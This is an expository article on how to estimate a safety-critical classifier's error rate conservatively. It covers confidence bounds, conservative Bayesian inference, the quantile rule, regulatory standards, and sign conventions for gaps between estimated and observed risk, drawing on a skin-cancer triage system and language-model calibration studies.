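# Conservative Estimation of Misclassification Risk in Safety-Critical Classifiers

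## What makes an estimate of a classifier's error rate conservative?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs of moles into benign or cancerous. Every practical classifier makes mistakes. Where a mistake can injure someone or cost a great deal, the people who operate, regulate or insure the classifier want to know how often to expect one, and they usually prefer an estimate that is too high rather than too low. An estimate of the error rate is conservative if it does not understate the true rate. Researchers interpret "does not understate" in at least three ways, and an estimate can be conservative in one sense but not in another.

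DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, is a classifier in clinical use. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, describes the procedure in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph a suspicious lesion with a smartphone and a special lens, and DERM assigns the image to one of seven types, including melanoma and benign. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. A false negative is therefore a missed cancer, while a false positive flags a lesion that isn't cancer and may lead to a needless biopsy.

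In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at one hospital department in the north-west of England. They could compare DERM's label with a biopsy result for 353 of them. In that group, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 21% of the lesions that were not cancer (its specificity). DERM labelled seven cancers as benign or as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous condition.

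When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM classifies it as the most severe of them. This makes the classifier cautious, but it doesn't make an estimate of its error rate conservative. The operator of a very cautious classifier can still report an error rate that is far too low.

Developers typically divide their labelled examples (inputs whose correct category is already known) into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set. They keep the calibration set out of training and use it afterwards to adjust the classifier's outputs or set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples suffice for most purposes. Developers use the test set only to count errors.

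### The true rate and the counted rate

Write X for an input drawn at random from the conditions of use, Y for its correct label, and Ŷ(X) for the label that the classifier gives it. The true error rate is

R = P(Y ≠ Ŷ(X)),

the probability that the two labels differ. Nobody observes R directly, since that would take the correct label of every input the classifier could meet. What an assessor can offer is an estimated risk, α̂, which is the error rate stated for the classifier by whatever method. What an assessor can count is the observed error rate, α_emp, the number of errors on a labelled test set divided by the size m of that set.

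Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for obtaining α̂ in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*. They used α_emp as the reference because the true rate is unavailable in practice, and scored each method by the gap δ = α̂ − α_emp, which is positive when the estimate exceeds the empirical rate.

R depends on both the classifier and the population. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2026), Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues pooled the company's own data and estimated DERM's specificity at 65.4%, three times the figure from the English hospital. Much of the difference probably arises because Earnshaw and colleagues could use only lesions that a dermatologist had found worrying enough to biopsy, which leaves out the easy benign ones.

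R also combines missed cancers and false positives in a single rate. Suppose 6% of lesions are cancers, the proportion that NICE gives for urgent referrals, and the classifier has the pooled sensitivity of 96.1% and the pooled specificity of 65.4%. Then R = 0.06 × 0.039 + 0.94 × 0.346, or about 0.33, and missed cancers contribute only 0.002 of it. An assessor who cares mainly about missed cancers will want a separate rate for them. The same definitions apply, with cancers alone as the population.

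The observed rate carries noise of its own. Each test case is in effect the toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability R. The number of errors in m independent tosses has mean mR and variance mR(1 − R), so α_emp has mean R and standard error

√(R(1 − R)/m),

which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one over repeated test sets. One of the test sets that Ghandwani and colleagues used held 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and several of their neural networks got about 15% of them wrong. With R = 0.15 and m = 8,000 the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/8,000), or about 0.004. A fresh test set of the same size would therefore give a rate between 14.2% and 15.8% about nineteen times in twenty. If α̂ exceeds α_emp by 0.3 percentage points, it may well still lie below R.

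Counts in medical studies are often much smaller. A sensitivity of 95.3% with seven misses implies about 150 cancers, so the standard error of the 4.7% miss rate is about 1.7 percentage points. Earnshaw and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 90.5% to 98.1% for the sensitivity, which corresponds to a miss rate of 1.9% to 9.5%, a fivefold range. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

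The formula accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the cases are independent and representative, which they may not be. The company's NHS data on DERM covered 85,955 lesions on 72,390 people, so some patients contributed more than one lesion, and only 27,747 of the lesions met the conditions for use in the sensitivity figure. Walton and colleagues warn that all the studies they reviewed in full excluded a substantial proportion of participants, which may bias the results. A larger test set with the same exclusions would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

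### Three meanings of "conservative"

In the weakest sense, an estimate is conservative if its mean over many repetitions of the assessment, each with new data, is at or above R, or E[α̂] ≥ R. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple estimate of this kind for how often a language model produces no acceptable answer in a fixed number of attempts at a question, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no failure. If k of n labelled cases fail, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), as if one further case were certain to fail. Its mean is R + (1 − R)/(n + 1), which is never below R.

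An estimate that is above the true error rate on average can still be well below it in a single assessment. For example, if the true error rate is 5% and the test set has 99 cases, the stated rate is (k + 1)/100, where k is the number of errors found, and its mean is 5.95%. But under the binomial distribution, there is a 26% probability that the test finds three errors or fewer, which makes the stated rate 4% or lower. In about 4% of assessments, the test finds at most one error, and the stated rate is 2% or lower, less than half the true rate.

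More data does not make understatement rarer. The safety margin (1 − R)/(n + 1) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 8,000 cases and R = 0.15, the margin is about 0.0001 and the standard error is about 0.004, so the estimate falls below R almost half the time, though the shortfalls are small.

Several published results concern averages. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, prove that their estimated failure probability is not too low in expectation over both the calibration data and the inputs. Ghandwani and colleagues call a method conservative when δ ≥ 0, and they report δ as an average over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The gap δ can therefore be negative on many of the splits even when the reported average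 is positive.

A stronger requirement is that α̂ be at least R with a stated confidence, P(α̂ ≥ R) ≥ 1 − β, with β set to, say, 0.05. The probability is over random draws of the test data, with R fixed. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact upper confidence limit from the binomial distribution, meets this requirement. In the example with 99 cases, the 95% bound falls below the true 5% only when the classifier makes at most one error, so it is too low in about 4% of assessments instead of 26%. But it also gives a higher estimate, about 10% for a typical count of five errors, which is twice the true rate.

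The same distinction applies to conformal prediction, a method that uses a calibration set to build sets of labels containing the true one with at least a chosen probability. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that, with a target of 90% and 1,000 calibration cases, the sets produced by a single calibration typically contain the true label between 88% and 92% of the time. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, points out that an operator normally calibrates only once. For that situation, Colombo cites a general inequality under which the success rate is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²), where 1 − α is the target and n is the number of calibration cases. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, γ is about 0.039, so a target of 90% assures a success rate of about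 86%.

Whether the averaged guarantee is enough depends on who bears the consequences. An insurer that covers hundreds of separately assessed classifiers can perhaps accept it, because overestimates on some policies offset underestimates on others. A hospital with one classifier has no other estimates to offset an underestimate, so a confidence level is more useful to it.

The third meaning comes from the assessment of safety-critical software, and it treats the failure probability as uncertain. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains the approach. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses evidence-based beliefs about the failure probability before testing, and updates it on the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference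 (CBI), they specify only the part they have evidence for, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand, and report the worst conclusion over all priors consistent with that part. An estimate is conservative in this sense if it is at least as high as the estimate any of these priors would give.

This definition does not compare the estimate with R, so if the 90% confidence was misplaced, the worst case over all admissible priors can still be below R. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the conservatism of CBI as "relative, not absolute" because the worst-case prior depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Any error from reusing one claim's worst-case prior for another claim will therefore be towards unjustified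 optimism, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns.

### Why conservatism is not enough

An assessor who always states an error rate of 100% is never too low. The statement is conservative in all three senses, for every classifier, and requires no data. Singh and colleagues use this case to show why they ask for two properties and not one. The estimate should be conservative, and it should also be accurate, meaning close to the true rate. (This is the accuracy of the estimate. A poor classifier can have a very accurate estimate of its error rate.)

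A confidence level does not remove the difficulty. An assessor could roll a twenty-sided die, state 0% on a one and 100% on anything else, and satisfy the second definition at 95% confidence without looking at the classifier. A guarantee is therefore a minimum condition, and among methods that meet the same guarantee, the better one gives figures closer to R. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a similar point about systems that report their own uncertainty, noting that a system is not very useful if it constantly signals doubt about cases it could handle well.

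The two requirements conflict in practice. Singh and colleagues obtained their proof for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category. When Ghandwani and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers, they judged that the provably conservative construction would give estimates too high to be accurate. They chose a looser construction, which was conservative in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

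### The average input and the single input

R is an average over all the inputs the classifier receives. It can differ greatly from the risk that matters to a patient with a particular lesion, which is the probability of error given that input, P(Y ≠ Ŷ(X) | X = x). Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with a method that always succeeds on A and never on B. A classifier that behaved this way would have an error rate of 10%. An estimate of 12% would be conservative and fairly accurate for the population as a whole, but far too low for members of group B, whom the classifier always gets wrong.

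Many classifiers give each input a confidence score, and these scores matter for decisions. In Rudner and Toner's example of an eye scan, a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a classifier would label neither as likely diseased. But even well-calibrated scores are averages over a group. If eight in ten scans with a score of 80% show disease, the score is right for the group, but the risk may still vary from scan to scan. Colombo cites proofs from 2012 that no method with a finite calibration set can provide a guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

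DERM's developers and outside researchers have tested it mainly on people with white skin. In the two studies for which NICE gives figures, none of the participants in one and 1% in the other had black skin. An overall sensitivity of 96% or 97% was therefore measured almost entirely on other patients. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the NICE committee considered the numbers too small to rely on. It recommended that a health professional review DERM's result for these patients.

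## Why is it worse to understate the error rate than to overstate it?

An operator who underestimates the error rate keeps too few staff to catch mistakes, sets aside too little money to cover them, or deploys a classifier that should not be used. An operator who overestimates it pays for idle staff and reserves, or rejects a classifier that would have helped. In safety-critical work, people usually judge the losses from underestimating to be larger. The larger they are by comparison, the further above the best guess the estimate should be.

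### The quantile rule

Suppose that each unit by which the estimate α̂ falls short of the true rate R costs c_u, and each unit by which it exceeds R costs c_o. The assessor doesn't know R but has a probability distribution for it. Raising the estimate slightly saves c_u per unit if R lies above it and wastes c_o per unit if R lies below it. The increase is worthwhile as long as

c_u · P(R > α̂) > c_o · P(R ≤ α̂).

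Expected cost is lowest where the two sides are equal, which happens when

P(R ≤ α̂) = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

The best estimate is therefore the c_u/(c_u + c_o) quantile of the assessor's belief about R. This is the median if understating and overstating R are equally harmful, and the 95th percentile if understating is 19 times as harmful. If overstating is more harmful, the estimate falls below the median, so the rule supports conservatism only when understating is more harmful.

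In the earlier example, a test found five errors in 99 cases. An assessor who began by treating every value of R as equally likely would then have a distribution with a median of 5.6%. If understating R is 19 times as bad as overstating it by the same amount, the best estimate is about 10.2%. If it is 99 times as bad, the best estimate is about 12.6%.

Forecasters have long used this rule. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives its general form and notes that such quantiles are often called "value-at-risk" in finance. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies it to someone who buys protection at a cost C per unit and loses L per unit of uncovered damage. The best amount of protection is the 1 − C/L quantile of the damage. A buyer needs the 95th percentile if protection costs a twentieth of the loss, but only the median if it costs half.

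The rule also assumes that loss grows linearly with the size of the mistake. If loss grows with the square, making large shortfalls disproportionately bad, the best estimate is a related quantity called an expectile, which depends on how large the possible shortfalls are as well as how probable they are.

Ghandwani and colleagues, two of whom work for the reinsurer Munich Re, argue that understating the error rate is worse, but they do not quantify the harm from understating or overstating it. They reason that a classifier's user wants to be ready for the losses that errors cause. In melanoma detection, they consider a missed case worse than needless treatment. In offshore wind farms, a missed fault and a false alarm can both be very expensive. Given such stakes, they prefer that the user be "a little over-prepared". Their argument supports adding a margin but does not determine its size.

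An insurer faces the same choice when it sets a price. Suppose it covers 10,000 decisions, pays €1,000 per error, and charges for an error rate of 4%. It collects €400,000, but if the true rate is 6%, it pays out €600,000. Had it charged for 8%, it would have collected €200,000 more than it needed, or lost the customer to a cheaper rival. Undercharging is clearly worse for a small insurer if the shortfall could bankrupt it. For a large insurer with many policies, the two mistakes may cost nearly the same.

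### A deployment decision

Many assessments end in a decision to accept or reject a classifier. Suppose a hospital will use a classifier for a task only if its error rate is at most 5%, the rate the hospital's staff achieve now. The hospital tests each candidate on 100 cases. It could compare either the observed error rate or the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound with the 5% limit. For each rule, the binomial distribution gives the chance of accepting an unfit classifier with a true error rate of 8% and the chance of accepting a fit one with a true error rate of 2%.

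| Rule for acceptance | Errors allowed in 100 cases | Chance of accepting the unfit classifier | Chance of accepting the fit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 5 | 18% | 98% |
| 95% upper bound at most 5% | 1 | 0.2% | 40% |

If the hospital uses the observed rate as its estimate, it approves the unfit classifier almost one time in five. At 10,000 cases a year, that classifier makes 300 more errors than the staff did. Using the bound instead nearly eliminates this outcome, but the hospital then rejects the fit classifier 60% of the time. Each year without the fit classifier also results in 300 avoidable errors.

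Counted this way, the two mistakes are equally bad per year, so the case for caution depends on how long each one lasts. The hospital can correct a wrongful rejection by testing further. With 500 cases, the fit classifier passes the stricter rule about 97% of the time. The hospital can discover a wrongful acceptance only through errors in use, and may not notice it even then. Salako (2020) notes in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* that false negatives can be very difficult to identify in fields like medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. If nobody follows up with the patients the classifier clears, the extra errors can continue for years.

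### Error rates and the size of losses

So far every error has cost the same. Salako's main result concerns what happens when they don't. Let a false negative cost 1 and a false positive cost a smaller amount l. The expected loss per case is

E = l · P(false positive) + P(false negative).

Many mixtures of errors give the same average loss E. The error rate is lowest, at E, when every error is a false negative, and highest, at E/l, when every error is a false positive (provided that l is larger than E). For example, if l = 0.1 and E = 0.02, a classifier that makes only false negatives is wrong in 2% of cases, with a loss of 1 per error, while one that makes only false positives is wrong in 20% of cases, with a loss of 0.1 per error. Both have the same average loss, but the standard deviation of the loss per case is 0.14 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

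Salako proves that this holds for any set of loss sizes, not just two. Among all classifiers with a given expected loss, the most reliable ones have the most variable losses and are the most likely to fail with a large loss. The comparison holds expected loss fixed, so it doesn't mean that improving a classifier makes its failures worse. Classifiers at these extremes are rare in practice. A single false alarm during testing shows that a classifier's errors are not all false negatives, and where 6% of lesions are cancers, missed cancers cannot exceed 6% of cases. Salako is concerned with classifiers that come close to the extremes.

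A conservative error rate gives limited information about harm because it does not distinguish false negatives from false positives. Suppose a false negative has a loss of 1 and a false positive has a smaller loss, l. If u is an upper bound on the error rate, the expected loss at that rate can be anything from u · l to u. With u = 5% and l = 0.1, it can range tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. To estimate harm cautiously, an assessor must either assume that every error is a false negative or bound the false negatives separately.

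Reducing expected loss can even mean accepting a higher error rate. Salako simulated pairs of classifiers, using 100,000 randomly generated patterns of agreement and error, and combined each pair's outputs by the rule that gave the smallest expected loss. When false negatives were rare and false positives caused little loss, the most reliable classifier with the same expected loss as the combination could be more than a hundred times as accurate. An operator choosing by error rate alone would reject the combination, although it does no more harm on average and its failures mostly do little harm.

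A worst-case analysis can also be too optimistic if its data don't distinguish false positives from false negatives. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how many further correct decisions a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's next manoeuvre would need after one failure to restore 95% confidence in it. In one scenario, a worst-case analysis that distinguished the two types of error required about a thousand times as many correct decisions as one that only counted failures.

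Errors of the same type can differ in severity as well. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long et al., 2025) compares two classifiers on four cases. Both are right on three and wrongly label one negative case as positive, the first with a score of 0.7 and the second with 0.8. Their error rates are equal, but the second is more dangerous when people act on the score, for instance when a doctor treats more aggressively because the score is higher.

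### What standards and regulators ask for

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by "safety integrity level". *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that even the lowest level allows no more than one dangerous failure in ten demands. How confident the assessor must be that a system meets its limit varies within the standard. According to *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions*, a guide for engineers from the chip maker Analog Devices, one route to compliance that relies on field experience requires hardware failure data at 90% confidence, while another clause requires only 70%. If one reads a confidence level as a percentile of belief, the quantile rule implies that understating the failure rate is weighted against overstating it by 9 to 1 in the first case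 and 7 to 3 in the second.

The standard sets no comparable requirement for software. Annex D of Part 7 tabulates how much failure-free history would support each integrity level, at confidence levels such as 99%. But the contents list of BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7* (2000) marks the annex as "informative", which means it is guidance. exida's *Determining Software Safety* quotes the annex's description of itself as "initial guidelines", for use only by people competent in statistical analysis. A classifier is software, so IEC 61508 gives its developer a method but no confidence level that the classifier must meet.

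Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that Britain's nuclear regulator recommends 99% confidence. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer-based system that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B power station, to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. With no failures, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is ln(100)/5,000, or about 0.92 per thousand, just below the claimed limit.

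Three documents matter most for self-driving cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI components. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as frameworks for building a safety argument and cite no confidence level from either. The 95% criterion in their examples is illustrative and was not derived from the strictest ISO 26262 grade. They also point out that nobody has yet calibrated their bounds on classifier error to the rate of road accidents.

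The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. It describes the second issue of its machine learning guidance as a first set of usable objectives that is not yet definitive or detailed. It also commissioned a two-year research project on how developers could show that they meet the objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final report, lists three lines of work, including how to guarantee that a model performs on new data as it did in testing. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. EASA has said that its AI rulemaking will build on the existing guidance.

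A single figure for all classifiers may not be the right goal. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system should shape the performance requirements for each model in it. On this view, the acceptable error rate for a runway detector depends on what the rest of the aircraft does when the detector is wrong. This also resolves part of Salako's difficulty, because analysts who start from the hazard have to assess missed runways and false detections separately.

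### The costs of excessive caution

Conservative estimates keep useful systems out of service, and this happens more often when the test set is small. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) tested a simulated classifier on 200 cases of one class and observed an error rate of 3%, with a computed upper bound of 7.3%. A 5% limit would reject this classifier if applied to the bound, though its observed rate is within the limit. In another simulation, increasing the test set from 150 cases to 300 lowered the bound from 12.3% to 7.9%, while the observed rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

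Lack of data explains only part of the margin, so the usual defence, that developers can reduce it by collecting more data, is only partly convincing. When Günther and Liggesmeyer checked their method on simulated scores, the bound fell below the true rate in only about six cases in a million, which is far more protection than a 95% guarantee requires. For six errors in 200, the exact 95% binomial bound is about 5.8%. A good part of the gap between the observed rate of 3% and their bound of 7.3% therefore came from the method, and a developer could remove that part without any new tests.

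Caution also causes needless fallbacks. Some systems add a "safety wrapper", a program that withholds a classifier's output when it looks doubtful and leaves the rest of the system to manage without it. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli argue that a missing answer is much easier to handle than a wrong one (*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, 2023). But a wrapper also withholds correct answers. Suppose that a classifier is right 95% of the time, and that the wrapper catches four-fifths of its errors but also blocks correct answers in 10% of all cases. The rate of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 1%, but the rate of correct outputs falls from 95% to 85%, and the system has to fall back in the remaining 14% of cases. A wrapper that relies on overstated risks will block even more correct answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. Sending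 a scan to a radiologist takes a few minutes, but a car that stops unexpectedly on a motorway creates a new hazard.

A third objection is that margins accumulate. If the supplier of each component rounds its failure rate up, and the system's designer then adds the rates and rounds up again, the total may be far too high. The Analog Devices guide opposes "putting margin on top of margin on top of margin" and recommends using exactly the confidence level in the standard. The choice of confidence level matters most for reliable products. Moving from 70% to 90% confidence multiplies the stated failure rate by 1.9 when no failures have been observed, but by only 1.2 when there have been ten.

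Bishop and Povyakalo show that much of this accumulation is avoidable. Suppose a system has ten different software components, any of which can bring it down, and each passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The 95% bound for each component is ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.1%, and the ten bounds add up to 1% for the system. But the sum is right only if all ten components are as bad as their bounds, and ten such components would be extremely unlikely to all pass every test. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore compute a single bound from all the tests together, which is 0.1% for the whole system and doesn't require the components to fail independently. The method assumes representative tests and no failures, so it can't be applied directly to classifiers with error rates of several per cent, but an assessor who has the test results of all components can still follow its principle and apply the margin once,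 to the system.

### Caution in the estimate or in the decision

These objections suggest that the assessor could instead report an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, and leave the decision-maker to apply whatever caution the consequences call for. A similar approach is already normal for hardware. Bishop and Povyakalo describe how risk analysts combine failure data on mass-produced parts into a "best estimate" for the system.

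For a fixed test size, the two approaches can be made identical. In the hospital's test of 100 cases, "accept if the 95% bound is at most 5%" and "accept if the observed rate is at most 1%" accept the same classifiers, because both allow at most one error. The bound rises with the number of errors, so any limit on the bound corresponds to a limit on the observed rate. The approaches also agree if the assessor reports a full probability distribution for R, from which each user can take the mean or any percentile.

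The choice between reporting the observed error rate and its 95% upper bound matters when test sizes vary and the reader sees only one number. An observed rate of 1% might come from one error in 100 cases or from 100 errors in 10,000. The bound is 4.7% in the first case and about 1.2% in the second. A decision rule that uses only the observed rate treats the two classifiers alike. A reader who has only the bound is protected from relying too heavily on a small test, but cannot recover the best guess or adjust the figure for a different view of how much worse understatement is than overstatement. Unlike separate bounds, averages also add up correctly across components.

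The quantile rule applies when someone must choose an amount, such as a reserve or a number of staff, and the loss grows with each unit of excess or shortfall. For a yes-or-no decision about whether to use a classifier, if the loss is proportional to the number of errors, the expected loss depends only on the mean of R. Suppose the hospital's staff made errors in 10% of cases and the classifier made five errors in 99. The mean of the assessor's distribution is 5.9%, so switching would avoid about four errors per hundred cases on average. The 95% bound is 10.2%, so a hospital that compared that bound with 10% would reject the classifier despite its lower expected error rate. If the classifier's errors do more harm than the staff's, the hospital can allow for that by lowering the maximum error rate it accepts from the classifier, but raising the estimate as well would count the extra harm twice.

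The bound is still defensible in such a decision if a wrongful acceptance would be hard to notice or reverse, if losses grow faster than the number of errors, or if the law limits the true error rate. These conditions are common in safety-critical work, but they vary by use, and an assessor who supplies a figure to many users may not know which apply. If the assessor reports the number of errors, the test size and the confidence level alongside the bound, each user can see how much margin the bound already contains.

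## How is the gap between estimated and observed risk signed?

Ghandwani and colleagues use the gap δ = α̂ − α_emp, which is negative when the estimate is below the observed error rate. Researchers in neighbouring fields compare the same two quantities, but some subtract in the other order and others divide. A positive difference therefore means that the estimate is conservative in some papers and too low in others.

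### One gap under six conventions

For example, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and asked each how likely its answers were to be right. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, but 79% of those answers were right. This confidence implies an estimated error rate of α̂ = 12%, nine percentage points below the observed rate of α_emp = 21%.

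The table applies six conventions to these two numbers. Filling every row requires assuming that 12% was also the error rate on the training data, that both figures are long-run averages, and that a wrong answer corresponds to a borrower's default.

| Field | Formula | Result that means "risk understated" | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of classifiers | δ = estimated − observed error rate | negative | 12 − 21 = −9 points |
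| Calibration of confidence scores | mean confidence − accuracy | positive | 88 − 79 = +9 points |
| Learning theory | test error − training error | positive | 21 − 12 = +9 points |
| Statistics | bias = mean of the estimator − true value | negative | 12 − 21 = −9 points |
| Clinical prediction | observed ÷ expected events | above 1 | 21 ÷ 12 = 1.75 |
| Banking | estimated − realised default rate | negative | 12 − 21 = −9 points |

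The opposite signs for risk assessment and calibration follow from a line of algebra. If the assessor takes one minus the mean confidence as the estimate, then

δ = (1 − mean confidence) − (1 − accuracy) = accuracy − mean confidence.

Following earlier work in psychology, Michael and colleagues define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, which equals −δ. The same models therefore have an overconfidence of +9 points and a δ of −9 points.

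The identity holds only if the estimate comes from the confidence scores on the same inputs used to count errors. The gap δ depends on whatever figure the assessor states. An assessor who ignored the language models' confidence and stated an error rate of 25% would have a gap of +4 points, but the models would be as overconfident as before because their scores would not have changed.

### Ratios in clinical prediction

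Clinical researchers often divide the number of observed events by the number the model predicted to get the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its ratio of 1.23 means that there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. The events in such studies are usually illnesses, but an assessor of a classifier has to count errors. If the assessor counted correct answers, the language models' ratio would be 79/88, or 0.90, and a value below 1 would mean that the risk was underestimated.

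A ratio also shows how large the gap is relative to the stated rate, which a difference does not. A shortfall of nine points gives a ratio of 1.75 when the stated rate is 12%, but only 1.18 when it is 50%. The ratio is usually more informative for rare errors, because a gap of half a point looks negligible even if the true rate is six times the stated one.

Clinical research has no fixed sign convention either. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to validation studies, accepts both O/E and its inverse, E/O. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* uses E/O and reports values of 0.78 to 0.83, which mean that the predictions were too low. Its values for "calibration-in-the-large", a measure of average prediction error, are positive, which also indicates that the predictions were too low. But *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance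 across multiple studies* describes calibration-in-the-large as the difference between predicted and observed outcomes. If this is calculated as predicted minus observed, a positive value means that the predictions were too high.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly lists an O/E ratio above 1 as overprediction. The study's own ratio was 0.985, below 1, yet its model slightly overpredicted risk, with a predicted event rate of 30.1% and an observed rate of 29.6%. The mistake is harmless there because the model was nearly right on average. With a ratio of 1.75, however, a reader who relied on that definition would conclude that the model was very cautious when it had actually underpredicted risk.

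### Two meanings of "empirical risk"

In learning theory, "empirical risk" has long meant the average loss on the training sample. *Exact and empirical estimation of misclassification probability* (Nedelko, 2014) uses the term in this sense and treats empirical risk as one of several ways to estimate the true error rate. The observed rate α_emp is also an empirical average, but over test cases. The training average is therefore a candidate for α̂, which is checked against α_emp.

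The two fields also define "bias" differently. Statisticians usually define the bias of an estimator as its mean minus the true value, so an estimator that is too low on average has a negative bias. Nedelko defines the bias of empirical risk as the mean true error rate minus the mean training error, so the bias is positive when the training error is too low on average.

Confusing the two averages can reverse the sign of δ. Nedelko analyses a simple classifier that divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell the most common label among its training cases, or a random label if it has none. Suppose there are two labels, 500 training cases and 100 cells. Each of 99 cells receives 0.2% of the inputs, the last cell receives the rest, and all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. The training error is always zero, because the classifier gets every cell with a training case right. But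 each of the 99 small cells has a 36.8% chance of having no training case, and then a 50% chance of getting the wrong label, so the expected true error rate is 0.198 × 0.368 × 0.5, or about 3.6%.

If an assessor states an error rate of 2% for this classifier, the gap is +2 points relative to the training average and about −1.6 points relative to a typical test-set count. A reader who takes "empirical risk" to mean the training average, as is usual in learning theory, would call the estimate conservative even though it is little more than half the true rate.

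### What expected calibration error leaves out

Publications on confidence scores usually report an unsigned measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes. To compute it, a researcher sorts the N test cases into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence score, for example with all scores between 0.8 and 0.9 in one bin. Within each bin, the researcher compares the mean score, conf(B_m), with the fraction of correct labels, acc(B_m), and then averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size |B_m|:

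ECE = Σ (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Without the absolute value, the sum would be easy to simplify. The weighted average of the bin accuracies is the overall accuracy, and the weighted average of the bin scores is the mean confidence, so

Σ (|B_m|/N) · (acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)) = accuracy − mean confidence = δ,

provided again that α̂ is one minus the mean confidence. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, which gives

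ECE ≥ |δ|.

ECE thus limits the size of the gap. If a classifier's mean confidence is 92% and its ECE is 3%, the estimated error rate is 8% and the observed rate must lie between 5% and 11%. But ECE does not show whether the observed rate is above or below 8%. Ghandwani and colleagues mention the inequality to explain why earlier studies of calibration do not settle which methods give good estimates of the error rate.

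A small example shows how much information is lost. Suppose that half the cases have a score of 0.9 and half have a score of 0.6, so the mean confidence is 75%. In all three of the following cases the ECE is 10 points:

- The classifier is right on 80% of the first half and 50% of the second, and δ is −10 points.
- It is right on 80% and 70%, and δ is zero.
- It is right on 100% and 70%, and δ is +10 points.

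Published results contain the same ambiguity. In one test, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues could calculate the correct probability from American life tables, so chance variation in a test sample did not affect the results. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it understated its error rate by 2.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 overstated its own by 1.4. An assessor who wants a conservative estimate would therefore prefer Claude Sonnet 3.7, despite its higher ECE.

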